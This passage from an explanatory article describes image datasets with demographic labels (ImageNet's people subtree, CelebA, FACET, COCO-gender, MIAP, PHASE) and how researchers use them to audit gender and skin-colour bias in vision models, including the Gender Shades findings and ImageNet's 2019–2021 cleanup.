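# Image Datasets with Demographic Labels and Their Use in Auditing Gender Bias

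## What demographic image datasets are and how an audit uses them

A demographic image dataset is a collection of photographs labelled with attributes of the people in them, such as gender, age group, skin colour or ethnicity. Researchers use these demographic labels to test whether a computer vision model, a program that classifies, describes or searches images, works equally well for different groups of people.

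The datasets vary greatly in size and origin. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people who agreed to take part and described themselves. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides labels for almost 200 million human figures in a collection of some 400 million captioned images from the web. Software assigned these labels, and nobody asked the people shown for consent or for their own descriptions.

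### Perceived gender, self-reported gender and gender identity

A photograph does not show how people think of their own gender, so the word "gender" in a dataset's documentation has to be read carefully. Perceived gender is the gender that a viewer or a model assigns to a person from appearance. Self-reported gender is the gender, or the pronouns, that the photographed person states. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, and no image dataset contains it directly. A self-report is the best available evidence of it, and much better evidence than a stranger's impression. For example, a viewer may well label a woman with cropped hair and work clothes "male" when she writes "she/her" on her own form.

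Most datasets record perceived gender, whatever they call it. CelebA, a popular set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, has an attribute named "Male". Park and He (2026) point out in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* that this label reflects how somebody else classified the faces, and that the documentation gives little information about who did so or how they settled unclear cases. FACET, a test set of 32,000 images from Meta, uses the more careful name "perceived gender presentation". Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues explain in *FACET* that nobody can determine gender purely from an image, so their annotators recorded whether a person appears to have more stereotypically female attributes, more stereotypically male ones, or attributes outside that binary. For FHIBE, participants were asked for their pronouns, which avoids guessing from the image.

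Researchers dispute whether anyone should label gender from appearance. The choice of label also determines what an audit can measure. A model works from pixels, so perceived gender is a reasonable label for testing how the model responds to people who look like women. It cannot support conclusions about people who identify as women, because viewers will have labeled some of them as men.

### ImageNet, WordNet and the models under test

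ImageNet is the dataset behind much of modern computer vision. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) built it on WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups English words into sets of synonyms. Each set, or synset, stands for one concept, and the synsets form a hierarchy from general to specific, such as dog, working dog, husky. For each synset, the team gathered candidate pictures from image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the concept.

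The 2009 version of ImageNet covered categories such as animals, vehicles and furniture, but had no branch for people. By the time *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) examined it, ImageNet had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, called synsets. The "person" branch, or people subtree, contained 2,832 of them. This subtree is easy to overlook because most research uses a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). ImageNet's own labels give a person's role, such as referee or guitarist, but not their gender. Yang and colleagues later had crowdworkers label gender, skin colour and age for part of the subtree.

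Many of the models that auditors now test are vision-language models, which take both images and text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses one network to turn an image into a list of numbers and another to do the same for text. Training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet makes the lists for an image and its caption similar. To classify a photograph, a user writes candidate descriptions ("a photo of a doctor", "a photo of a nurse") and picks the one whose list is closest to the image's.

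A question-answering model instead passes the output of an image network to a large language model, which writes a reply. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes recent systems as gradually converging on this design. CLIP-type models are still being developed, and *Clipstral* (2026) introduces a new one. The two families also share parts. Gemma and Qwen, text-generating models tested in *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), use image networks from SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type model. An auditor who finds a gender gap in the image network therefore has some reason to look for it in the text-generating model as well.

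### Dataset audits and model audits

A dataset audit counts who appears in a dataset and which words, objects or roles appear with them. Girrbach and colleagues audited LAION-400M and found that crime-related and negative content appeared with men, and with people their software labelled as Black or Middle Eastern, more often than they would have expected from the dataset's make-up.

Simple counts can mislead because they don't show which traits accompany a label. In CelebA, annotators labelled women "Attractive" more often than men. Park and He found that faces with a set of traits associated with ageing and masculinity had lower odds of receiving the label than faces with a youthful, feminine-coded appearance, and that the drop was much steeper for women than for men. An auditor who only compared counts would miss this difference and might conclude that the dataset flatters women.

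A model audit tests whether a model's outputs differ between groups of people. If the task has a right answer, the auditor checks whether the model finds it less often for one group. Gustafson and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises skateboarders more reliably when they look stereotypically male. In other cases there is no right answer, and the auditor compares the model's answers across groups. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) reports a test of this sort, with questions such as whether the person in the picture looks polite. A model that answers "yes" more often for one group than for another is treating the groups differently, and the test found such differences between skin-tone groups in every model it covered. Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE and found both kinds of problem. Models performed worse on older people, and general-purpose models produced strongly stereotyped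 associations that varied with people's pronouns and ancestry.

Girrbach and colleagues tested how well an audit of training data predicts a model's gender bias, using versions of CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on LAION-400M. A simple linear fit on how often each gender appeared alongside particular words predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in those models. This link is strong enough to make dataset audits worthwhile, but the direct counts leave about a third of the bias unpredicted, so auditors still need to test the model itself.

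### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has 200 photographs of people at work, 150 of men and 50 of women, and uses two models to predict each person's occupation. Each model gets 176 right, an accuracy of 88 per cent. The auditor then splits the answers by gender.

| | Men (150 images) | Women (50 images) | All (200 images) | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, correct | 141 (94%) | 35 (70%) | 176 (88%) | −24 points |
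| Model B, correct | 132 (88%) | 44 (88%) | 176 (88%) | 0 points |

The gender gap is the score on images of women minus the score on images of men. Model A fails on three women in every ten, and its overall score gives no hint of this, because the overall score is an average weighted by the size of each group:

0.75 × 94% + 0.25 × 70% = 88%

The smaller the share of women in a test set, the less the model's errors on images of women affect its overall accuracy. If the test set had 190 men and 10 women, Model A's overall accuracy would rise to about 93 per cent, even though its accuracy for each group would be unchanged.

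The example also shows why a model audit needs labels attached to single images. If the auditor knew only that there were 150 men, 50 women and 24 wrong answers, accuracy for women could be anywhere from 52 per cent, if all the errors fell on women, to 100 per cent, if they all fell on men. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues published the demographic breakdown of each category but, for ethical reasons, held back the labels of individual pictures. The breakdown is useful for auditing the dataset, but outsiders cannot use it to score a model separately on women and men.

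Even a label for the whole image is too coarse when a photograph shows several people. If a woman plays the guitar while a man watches, and the model fails to detect the guitarist, the auditor has to know which of them the error concerns. FACET has a box around each person, with the role and demographic labels attached to the box. Girrbach and colleagues also label each person, and they call an image "female" or "male" only if it shows nobody of the other gender.

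### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known early model audit, tested three commercial services that labelled photographs of faces "male" or "female". The services came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and the tests took place in April and May 2017. Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two existing collections of faces and found them unsuitable because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of the other, while darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 and 7.4 per cent respectively.

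So Buolamwini and Gebru made their own dataset. They wanted freely usable photographs of public figures, with roughly equal numbers of women and men and a wide range of skin colour, and national parliaments met these criteria. They picked countries that ranked high for women's share of seats, three in Africa (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three in northern Europe (Finland, Iceland and Sweden), and took the official portraits of 1,270 members from government websites.

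For Gender Shades, three annotators, including its two authors, labelled gender from each parliament member's name, title and appearance. These labels record perceived gender, though a title such as "Ms" on a parliamentary website is better evidence than appearance alone. For skin type, a dermatologist gave the definitive labels using the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification from dermatology. Gender Shades acknowledges that the scale is coarse at the darker end. It groups types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly to reduce the effect of labels that are off by one step.

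The table gives the percentage of people in each group whose gender the service got wrong.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

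A buyer who saw only the top row might have thought Microsoft's service was ready for general use. Splitting the results by gender reveals a problem but hides how much it varies among women. The 10.7 per cent error rate for all women combines 1.7 per cent for lighter-skinned women with 20.8 per cent for darker-skinned women. Groups defined by two or more attributes, such as darker-skinned women, are called intersectional groups, and *Gender Shades* is a major reason auditors now look at them.

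Nearly all the darker-skinned members sat in African parliaments, and the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform, so poor photographs could have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members varied most in skin colour. The same pattern appeared there, with Microsoft's service misclassifying 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The South African sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, which weakens some of the comparisons, but the result still makes photo quality an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. It does not prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru thought that face shape, or local habits of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data, might also have played a part.

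After these error rates were published, the vendors updated their systems and cut the gaps substantially, especially for darker-skinned women, according to the summary in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). IBM has since discontinued the Watson service and set 1 December 2021 as the date for deleting what remained of it. Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would stop offering gender prediction in its general face service, and that existing customers could use the feature until 30 June 2023.

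### The steps of an audit

Later audits mostly ask about something other than gender classification, but the work follows much the same order.

1. Decide which images and which categories of people belong in the test. ImageNet's people subtree needed heavy filtering before anyone could sensibly count who was in it.
2. Obtain the labels. Annotators can assign them by hand, a model can assign them at scale, or the people photographed can supply them with their consent. The law restricts who may hold such labels and for what purpose.
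3. Check what the gender labels mean and how often they are wrong. Auditors measure label noise, the share of labels that disagree with the reference they should match, and Cohen's kappa, which gives the agreement between two labellers after removing what chance would produce.
4. Count the images in each group, intersectional groups included, and see whether there are enough to support a comparison.
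5. Choose a measure that suits the model's task, and compute the gender gap.
6. Separate gender from the rest of the photograph. If the women in a dataset mostly stand in kitchens and the men mostly hold tools, a gap between them may come from the kitchens and the tools. Such things are spurious features.
7. Work out which conclusions about the model the result supports, and for which people.

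## How the ImageNet people subtree was filtered and annotated

ImageNet's creators collected pictures of people the same way they collected pictures of dogs and vehicles. More than two thousand of the resulting categories were potentially offensive or could not be reliably identified from a photograph. In 2018, Yang and colleagues, two of whom had helped build ImageNet, began working out which categories to keep and which demographic groups appeared in the pictures.

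### How offensive and stereotyped categories got in

Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University started WordNet in 1985 as a dictionary, so it includes insults. When the ImageNet team adopted WordNet's nouns in 2009, it dropped every synset whose definition included a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur". Many offensive words in WordNet have no such warning, so they remained in ImageNet.

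To get a wider range of pictures, the team added related keywords to its searches and translated the nouns into other languages. Yang and colleagues explain in a 2019 post that search engines at the time relied mostly on captions and tags, which brought in many irrelevant pictures. Only about one result in ten was right. More than 50,000 workers on Mechanical Turk went through over 160 million candidates. Each worker saw a noun with its definition and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on every picture that matched the noun. For nouns that were hard to recognise in a picture, the system required more workers to agree.

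These checks removed irrelevant pictures but left stereotyped ones in. Search engines favour the most distinctive pictures of a thing, and workers tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows it. ImageNet's pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Requiring more workers to agree doesn't help here, because they have only the costume to judge by.

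### ImageNet Roulette and the events of 2019

The people categories drew little attention for ten years, until the researcher Crawford and the artist Paglen published the essay *Excavating AI* in September 2019. They found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser", a pregnant woman asleep on a plane under "snob", and a young woman on a beach towel under "kleptomaniac".

Crawford and Paglen trained a model on the people categories alone to show what it would learn from such labels, and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, a face detector located any faces and the model labelled each one. Barber (2019), in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, reported that the model chose from 2,395 categories and had labelled him a nobody. White users tended to get silly job titles, while people of colour reported getting racist slurs, according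 to Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*.

These reports are anecdotes, and Crawford and Paglen built Roulette to expose the worst of the data. Most models trained on ImageNet use the 1,000-category subset, which has only three categories of people, so they could not have produced these labels. Roulette showed how the people categories affect a model trained on them, but it was not evidence about the systems companies were running.

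Roulette did not start the clean-up, although Ruiz's headline credited the art project with the removal of the 600,000 images. Yang and colleagues had begun their project on 1 September 2018, disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, and submitted their paper in August. Crawford and Paglen's exhibition opened in Milan on 12 September, and the post announcing the removals appeared five days later, while Roulette was spreading on Twitter. Roulette may have influenced when the team announced the clean-up, and it brought the problem to a much wider public. The two groups also knew of each other's work, since the essay thanks Olga Russakovsky, a co-author of the ImageNet study. Crawford and Paglen took Roulette offline after 27 September, saying that it had made its point.

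Crawford and Paglen were less happy about the withdrawal of the downloads. Paglen told Barber that a historically important database had disappeared without any announcement. Chris Dulhanty, who wrote the model-based audit *Auditing ImageNet* (2019) with Alexander Wong, had asked the ImageNet team for data and received no reply. Crawford and Paglen argue that withdrawing a dataset does not undo its influence, because copies and trained models remain in use, and that it makes the source of their faults harder to trace. This is a real drawback for auditors, but leaving the pictures online would have kept thousands of people on display under insulting labels.

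### Removing the unsafe categories

Yang and colleagues first asked 12 graduate students in their department to mark each of the 2,832 synsets as offensive, sensitive or safe. The students came from four countries and included women and men. Offensive synsets were those that insult people in any context, such as slurs. Sensitive synsets were those that might hurt people if applied wrongly, and the instructions included nationality, religion, politics, sexual orientation and "woman" in this category. The students had to read each definition because a word like "lightweight" can mean a wrestler or a person of no importance. If in doubt, they were to mark the synset as unsafe.

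Annotators marked 1,593 synsets in the people subtree as unsafe, leaving 1,239. Ruiz reports that 438 of the unsafe synsets were offensive and 1,155 were sensitive, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist".

The students worked from a spreadsheet of words and definitions, without the pictures, which explains much of what critics later found. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) object that the study never defines "safe", and they report disturbing pictures in categories that had passed. Many pictures under "model" were pornographic, and "sleeper" included people photographed on trains and in bed without their knowledge. Yang and colleagues had themselves warned that "safe" describes only the word, and that applying the word to someone based on a photograph may still be wrong.

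### Rating imageability

Some harmless words describe people in ways a photograph can't show. Nobody can tell from a picture whether someone is a philanthropist, so a model trained on pictures labeled "philanthropist" will learn only what people expect philanthropists to look like. To find such words, Yang and colleagues used a measure from psychology called imageability, defined as "the ease with which the word arouses imagery". Crowdworkers rated each synset from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). The instructions gave "swimmer" and "ballet dancer" as examples of 5, and "liar" and "atheist" as examples of 1.

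To catch careless workers, the team mixed in 20 synsets with known answers, ten that should score 5 and ten that should score 1. It calculated each worker's root mean square error on these synsets and excluded anyone whose error was 2 or more. A worker who answered 3 every time would be off by 2 points on each one and so be excluded.

The team also varied the number of ratings per synset. After at least four, it checked whether the latest three all fell within one standard deviation of the mean of the earlier ones, and stopped if they did. For example, if the first four ratings are 4, 5, 4 and 5, their mean is 4.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.5. Three more ratings of 4 or 5 would end the process, but a 2 among them would prolong it. On average, a synset needed 8.8 ratings.

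The median score was 2.60. After looking through the results, Yang and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which only 158 synsets reached. "Rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20) passed, while "bookworm" (3.77) and "hobbyist" (1.20) failed. Of the 158 synsets that passed, 139 had at least 100 images, the minimum for the next stage.

| Stage | Synsets | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Original people subtree | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
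| After removing unsafe synsets | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Imageability of 4 or more | 158 | 133,697 |
| At least 100 images each | 139 | 13,900 sampled for labelling |

Workers rated how easily each word called up a picture, but a dataset needs labels that people can reliably infer from a picture. "Daughter" scored the maximum 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although nothing in a photograph marks a woman as somebody's sister. Yang and colleagues suggest that raters found these words easy because they thought of their own daughters and sisters. Familiarity also affected the scores. "Cotter", which means a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

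Gustafson and colleagues ran into the same problem when they built FACET. They considered using the scores to choose their own categories but decided that the scores did not transfer well. Many of the top-scoring words named a demographic group outright ("black woman" had 5 out of 5). Others, such as "mother", were easy to imagine but hard to verify, because an annotator who sees a woman with a child has to guess whether the child is hers.

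Yang and colleagues tested whether imageable categories are also easier for a model to classify. They trained a standard image classifier on 143 safe synsets with at least 1,000 images each. It was right 63.8 per cent of the time on synsets with an imageability score of 4 or more and 53.0 per cent on the rest. The correlation between imageability and accuracy was 0.23, so imageability accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

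The exceptions explain why the link is so weak. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored only 2.5 for imageability, but the classifier got 89 per cent of its pictures right because many showed ancient artefacts and no people. "Bridegroom" had a perfect imageability score but an accuracy of only 40 per cent, mainly because WordNet has two synsets for bridegrooms and the model confused them. High accuracy on a category is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned to recognise that kind of person.

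### Labelling gender, skin colour and age

Yang and colleagues chose the attributes to label by going through US anti-discrimination law. It protects people on grounds such as religion, disability and family status, most of which a photograph does not show. They kept three:

- **Gender:** Male, Female or Unsure. The labels record perceived gender, and Unsure covers both unclear pictures and people whose appearance does not fit the other two.
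- **Skin colour:** Light, Medium or Dark. The team merged the six groups of the individual typology angle, a measure from dermatology.
- **Age:** under 18, 18 to 40, 40 to 65, or over 65.

The researchers drew 100 random images from each of the 139 synsets, for a total of 13,900, which is enough to roughly estimate each category's makeup. A crowdworker saw an image with the synset and its definition, clicked on the face of everyone who looked like a member of the category, and ignored people who were tiny or in the background. The worker then ticked the labels that applied. The researchers had first tried finding people with a face detector but decided against it, because a detector that misses some groups more than others would distort the count.

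The labels apply to the whole image. If a picture shows a dark-skinned woman and a light-skinned girl, its labels are Dark, Light, Female, Adult and Child. These labels don't identify which of the two has dark skin, so they can't be used to count intersectional groups reliably when a picture shows several people.

To test the workers, the team included images that it had already labelled itself. It scored each answer by the overlap between the worker's labels and the correct ones, a measure called intersection over union:

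overlap = labels in both lists ÷ labels in either list

Suppose a worker takes the girl in this example for an adult and ticks Dark, Light, Female and Adult. The two lists contain five distinct labels and share four of them, so the overlap is 4/5, or 0.8. The team discarded all the work of anyone whose average overlap was below 0.5.

This test is lenient, at least for gender. For a picture of one light-skinned woman, the correct labels are Light, Female and Adult. If a worker answers Light, Male and Adult, the two sets share two of four distinct labels, an overlap of exactly 0.5. A worker could therefore get the gender wrong in every such picture and still pass if the other labels were right.

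The team relied on the consensus rule to catch these errors. At least two workers labelled each image, and a label counted only if it was chosen by at least two workers and at least half of those labelling the image. Two votes were therefore enough with up to four workers, while five workers required three. The team kept adding workers until the workers reached consensus. Two workers were enough for 70.8 per cent of the images, and four for 97.3 per cent.

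If two of four workers say Male and two say Female, both labels pass even though neither has a majority, as if the image showed both a man and a woman. This should be rare for gender, since at least two of any three workers who each pick Male or Female must agree, and a fourth would join only if something else, such as the person's age, were in dispute. The bigger limitation is that workers can agree and still be wrong about the person.

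Workers made 109,545 judgements, which produced 43,897 labels. Of these, 14,471 were for gender, about 4 per cent more than the number of images, so relatively few images can have had more than one gender label.

### Who was in the pictures

Some categories were mostly male and others mostly female, but women were clearly underrepresented overall. This is partly because of who holds which job and partly because search engines exaggerate the real gender ratio of occupations, as Matthew Kay and colleagues found in 2015. The labels don't show how much each cause contributed.

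Workers rarely chose the gender label Unsure, except in two categories. They gave it to 58.2 per cent of images in "birth", because these show newborn babies, and to 16.5 per cent in "scuba diver", because divers wear masks and suits. In these categories the label mostly means that workers could not tell the person's gender from the image, so it does not measure how many people fall outside the categories of male and female.

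The average share of images labelled Dark was 6.2 per cent. The share was much higher for "rapper" (66.4 per cent), "first lady" (51.9 per cent) and "basketball player" (34.5 per cent). The other 136 categories averaged about 5.2 per cent.

The results for "rapper" and "basketball player" fit a stereotype, but the result for "first lady" arose because most of the pictures are of Michelle Obama, who was First Lady when the team was building ImageNet. The study counted images rather than individuals, so one often-photographed woman could make up half a category.

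Luccioni and Crawford describe the "rapper" category as containing only Black men, while the crowdworkers labelled the skin colour in about two thirds of its images as Dark. Both can be true, because many Black people have skin that a worker would call medium. The 6.2 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of Black people in ImageNet.

### Why the team withheld the labels and proposed a balancing tool

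Yang and colleagues did not release the labels of individual images because some would inevitably be wrong, and people who found their own photographs labelled with the wrong gender, age or skin colour might be seriously distressed. They considered collecting more pictures of underrepresented groups, but expected the search engines to return the same biased results as before.

Instead, the team proposed a web tool that would rebalance a category without revealing its labels. A user would choose one attribute and a target, such as equal numbers of women and men, and the tool would remove images from the larger group until the numbers matched. They estimated that this could work for 131 synsets for gender, 117 for skin colour and 81 for age.

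Removing images to balance a category can reveal their labels. Suppose a category has 90 images of men and 10 of women. A tool that only evened out the numbers would leave out 80 images of men and return 10 of each. Anyone who compared the result with the full category would know that the team had labelled every missing image Male.

To prevent this, the tool would always leave out a tenth of the smaller group. In the example, it would return 9 women and 9 men, leaving out 81 images of men and one of a woman.

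| Category | Tool returns | Left out | Share of men among those left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 men, 10 women, without the rule | 10 men, 10 women | 80 men | 100% |
| 90 men, 10 women, with the rule | 9 men, 9 women | 81 men, 1 woman | 98.8% |
| 60 men, 40 women, with the rule | 36 men, 36 women | 24 men, 4 women | 85.7% |

The rule prevents anyone from being certain of a missing image's label, but it offers little other protection. Somebody who guessed that a missing image from the first category was labeled Male would still be right 81 times out of 82. The protection is better when the groups are closer in size, but those categories need balancing least. Users also had to request at least two groups, so nobody could request only the women, and each group needed at least 10 images, a condition that the example barely meets.

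Balancing also shrinks this category from 100 images to 18. The team did not offer to balance gender and skin colour together because too few images would be left.

The tool was meant for people who train models. Yang and colleagues admit that it would not let auditors calculate a model's error rates for different groups.

### What the team released

In October 2019 the team said it hoped to release its first updates by the end of the year. The new version of the full dataset came in March 2021, with a notice in which ImageNet (2021) reported removing 2,702 synsets. That would leave 130 people categories, not the 158 that had passed both filters.

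The released data support the figure of 158. Luccioni and Crawford counted 19,167 categories in the new version, 2,674 fewer than the original 21,841. The description of a copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, gives the same figures. The new version also has 1,043,587 fewer images than the old one, exactly the number in the 1,593 unsafe and 1,081 hard-to-picture synsets. The 2,702 in the notice therefore looks like a mistake.

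The same notice announced a version of the 1,000-category subset with blurred faces, because people often appear in its images of other things. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2022) found 562,626 faces in 17 per cent of the images and showed that blurring or covering them lowered a model's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Luccioni and Crawford found that 25,593 images from removed categories were still in the new version under other labels. Some of these changes were harmless, such as "songstress" becoming "singer", but a picture once labeled "lover" was now labeled "bosom". They also object more broadly that no filter can fix the practice of assigning people an identity from a photograph. Categories such as "stranger" and "friend" remained, though both depend on who is looking. The objection is stronger for these categories than for "trumpeter",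 since a picture can at least show someone playing a trumpet.

Few model builders seem to have adopted the cleaned version. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models from a popular online library, all trained on the large version of ImageNet or a variant of it. Only one used the 2021 release, although 20 of them came out after it. Most of the others used the 2011 original or companies' own copies, so new models were still being trained on the deleted categories.

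Yang and colleagues appear not to have released the balancing tool or the demographic labels. In August 2026, their project page linked to the paper and the 2019 post but offered neither the tool nor the labels. No later audit appears to have used the labels. Researchers who wanted to compare models on women and men in different roles had to find other photographs and label them from scratch.

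## Labelling people in web photographs by hand

Most gender audits of vision-language models have used one of four datasets: COCO-gender, MIAP, PHASE and FACET. All four add perceived-gender labels to photographs already collected for another purpose. The datasets differ in what the annotators saw, which answers they could give and which people they labelled.

### COCO-gender

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes from Flickr. It covers 80 kinds of object and has five human-written captions per photograph. "Person" is one of the 80 kinds, but there are no separate categories for women and men.

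In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested whether models exaggerate the links between gender and objects in their training data. They took gender labels from the captions, labelling a picture male if any caption contained "man" and female if any contained "woman". They removed pictures whose captions mentioned both.

This rule costs nothing to apply, but it drops three kinds of picture:

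- those whose captions use only neutral words, such as "person", "skier" or "tennis player"
- those whose captions use only other gendered words, such as "girl", "boy", "lady" or, taken literally, "men" and "women"
- those whose captions mention both a man and a woman, which removes many couples and families

Leaving out pictures with gender-neutral captions probably skews an audit. Captioners are more likely to write "person" when someone is far away, bundled up or hard to make out. The remaining pictures therefore show people whose gender is easy to see, and a model will make fewer gender mistakes on them than on other pictures.

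The rule also keeps some pictures it should drop. If a man and a woman share a bench and the captions mention only the man, the picture counts as male.

Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, paid crowdworkers to label the people directly. (Dora Zhao is the lead author here, and Jieyu Zhao was the lead author in 2017.) They started with the 40,504 images in COCO's 2014 validation set and kept every person whose bounding box covered at least 5,500 pixels, about 74 by 74 for a square box, which left 28,315 people in 15,762 images.

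Mechanical Turk workers saw each picture with a blue box around one person. They chose male, female or unsure, and rated skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale. Each task had 50 pictures, five with known answers, and workers could submit only if they got those five right. Three workers labelled each person, and the majority answer became the label. The label was male for 47.4 per cent of people, female for 23.7 per cent and unsure for 26.6 per cent. The remaining 2.2 per cent had no majority or had contradictory answers, most often because the person was a child, had a hidden face or did not fit a stereotype, such as a woman with short hair.

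About 63 per cent of the workers were men, which could have affected the labels. Dora Zhao and colleagues therefore compared pairs of workers who had labelled the same person. Mixed-gender pairs disagreed only slightly more than same-gender pairs (an average difference of 0.112 against 0.109), so the workers' gender seems to have mattered little.

The crowdworkers' labels also made it possible to check the caption labels. They matched 66.3 per cent of the 5,413 caption labels and contradicted only 1.4 per cent. In the other 32.3 per cent of images, no one could reliably assign a single gender, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed both women and men. Coverage was a bigger problem. The caption labels were right for only 3,591, or a third, of the 10,780 images to which the crowdworkers gave a single gender. Searching for more words and ignoring tiny figures improved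 both coverage and accuracy, but no version of the caption rule was nearly good enough to replace the workers.

Captions describe whole pictures, so Dora Zhao and colleagues also needed a label for each image. They used the label of the person with the largest box, unless the second-largest box held someone of the opposite gender and was more than half as big, in which case they labelled the image "both". If a woman's box covers 20,000 pixels, for example, the image counts as "both" when the man next to her has a box of 12,000 pixels, but as female when his box is 9,000. Images labelled female can therefore include men, so an auditor who wants pictures of women alone has to go back to the labels for individual people.

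The study's images come from COCO's 2014 validation set, which was meant for testing, but COCO's 2017 division puts most of that set in the training part. Of the 10,969 images in the study's analysis of skin colour, 9,609 are training images in the 2017 division. A model trained on that division has already seen most of the pictures in the audit, so its scores on them are weak evidence of how it treats new photographs.

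### MIAP

MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People) is Google's relabelling of 100,000 pictures from Open Images, a collection of about nine million Flickr photographs. Open Images already had boxes for "person", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which looked like gender labels. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding bias in image datasets, uses them as gender labels, with a rule much like the caption rule for COCO.

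Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, found that many people in these pictures had no box at all. The cause was the order of the work:

1. An image classifier proposed labels for the whole picture, such as "person", "woman" and "suit".
2. An annotator confirmed or rejected each proposal.
3. Annotators drew boxes, but only for the most specific labels that had passed. If both "person" and "woman" had passed, they drew boxes around women and ignored "person".

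One picture shows a woman with several men in suits. The classifier had proposed "person", "woman" and "suit" but not "man", so the annotators drew no boxes around the men. They also drew no boxes around women when the classifier proposed only "man".

Labels that specify age left more people without boxes. In one picture of a man and a woman, the classifier proposed "girl", an annotator rejected it because she was an adult, and "woman" was never proposed, so only the man got a box. In a picture of several young women of similar age, annotators drew boxes around only the two who looked to them like girls. Schumann and colleagues saw such omissions more often in pictures with boxes for "girl" or "woman" than in those with boxes for "boy" or "man", and suggest that this is because English speakers also call adult women girls. Someone whose gender was unclear could be left out even if the classifier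 had proposed all five labels.

Some of the gaps followed stereotypes. A wedding picture had a box for the bride but none for the groom, and a military picture had no box for a woman in uniform. This is a serious problem for an audit of person detectors, because missing the woman doesn't count as an error and correctly detecting her may count as a false alarm.

For MIAP, annotators first drew a box around every person, whatever their gender or age. They then recorded perceived gender presentation as predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine or unknown, and perceived age as young, middle, older or unknown. The guidelines contained a warning against relying on a single cue such as jewellery or short hair, and the example pictures included women with short hair. Schumann and colleagues did not offer a non-binary option because they regard non-binary as a gender identity, which nobody can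 label from a picture.

The number of boxes rose by 96,461, and 30,474 of the 100,000 pictures gained at least one.

| Boxes | Original | MIAP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 357,870 | 454,331 | +27% |
| Predominantly feminine | 76,283 | 100,672 | +32% |
| Predominantly masculine | 143,320 | 174,047 | +21% |
| Unknown gender | 138,267 | 179,612 | +30% |

The training pictures give a cleaner test of the old order, because annotators of the validation and test pictures had also drawn boxes for the general label "person". In the training pictures, the number of feminine boxes rose by 22 per cent and the number of masculine boxes by 11 per cent, which suggests the old order had lost a larger share of women than of men. These figures are approximate because the "original" column treats every "woman" box as feminine and every "man" box as masculine, and some of the change may come from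 annotators judging the same person differently.

Paid workers in India did the labelling, according to the data card, a standard description that comes with the dataset (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021, *Open Images Extended*). Where five or more people stood close together, the workers could draw one box around the whole group and give it one set of labels. An auditor should leave these group boxes out of a comparison between women and men. Boxes around paintings and figurines of people are marked, so they are easy to exclude.

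The released MIAP file lists gender as unknown for everyone whose perceived age is young, so MIAP cannot be used to test whether a detector treats girls and boys differently. MIAP also has no skin colour labels.

### PHASE

COCO and Open Images are carefully annotated, but many vision-language models learn from pictures that software has gathered from the web with little checking. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) created PHASE (Perceived Human Annotations for Social Evaluation) by labelling part of one such dataset, Google Conceptual Captions. It contains about 3.3 million pictures with their descriptions from web pages. Google had removed pornography and replaced names with general words, so that "Harrison Ford" became "actor", but had not tried to balance the demographics of the people shown.

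To find people, Garcia and colleagues ran an object detector and kept boxes larger than 5,000 pixels that it classed as a person with a confidence above 0.35. They checked these boxes by hand and discarded those that contained no person, several people or something other than a photograph. This left 35,347 people in 18,889 images, of which 4,614 came from the validation set and 14,275 from a random part of the training set.

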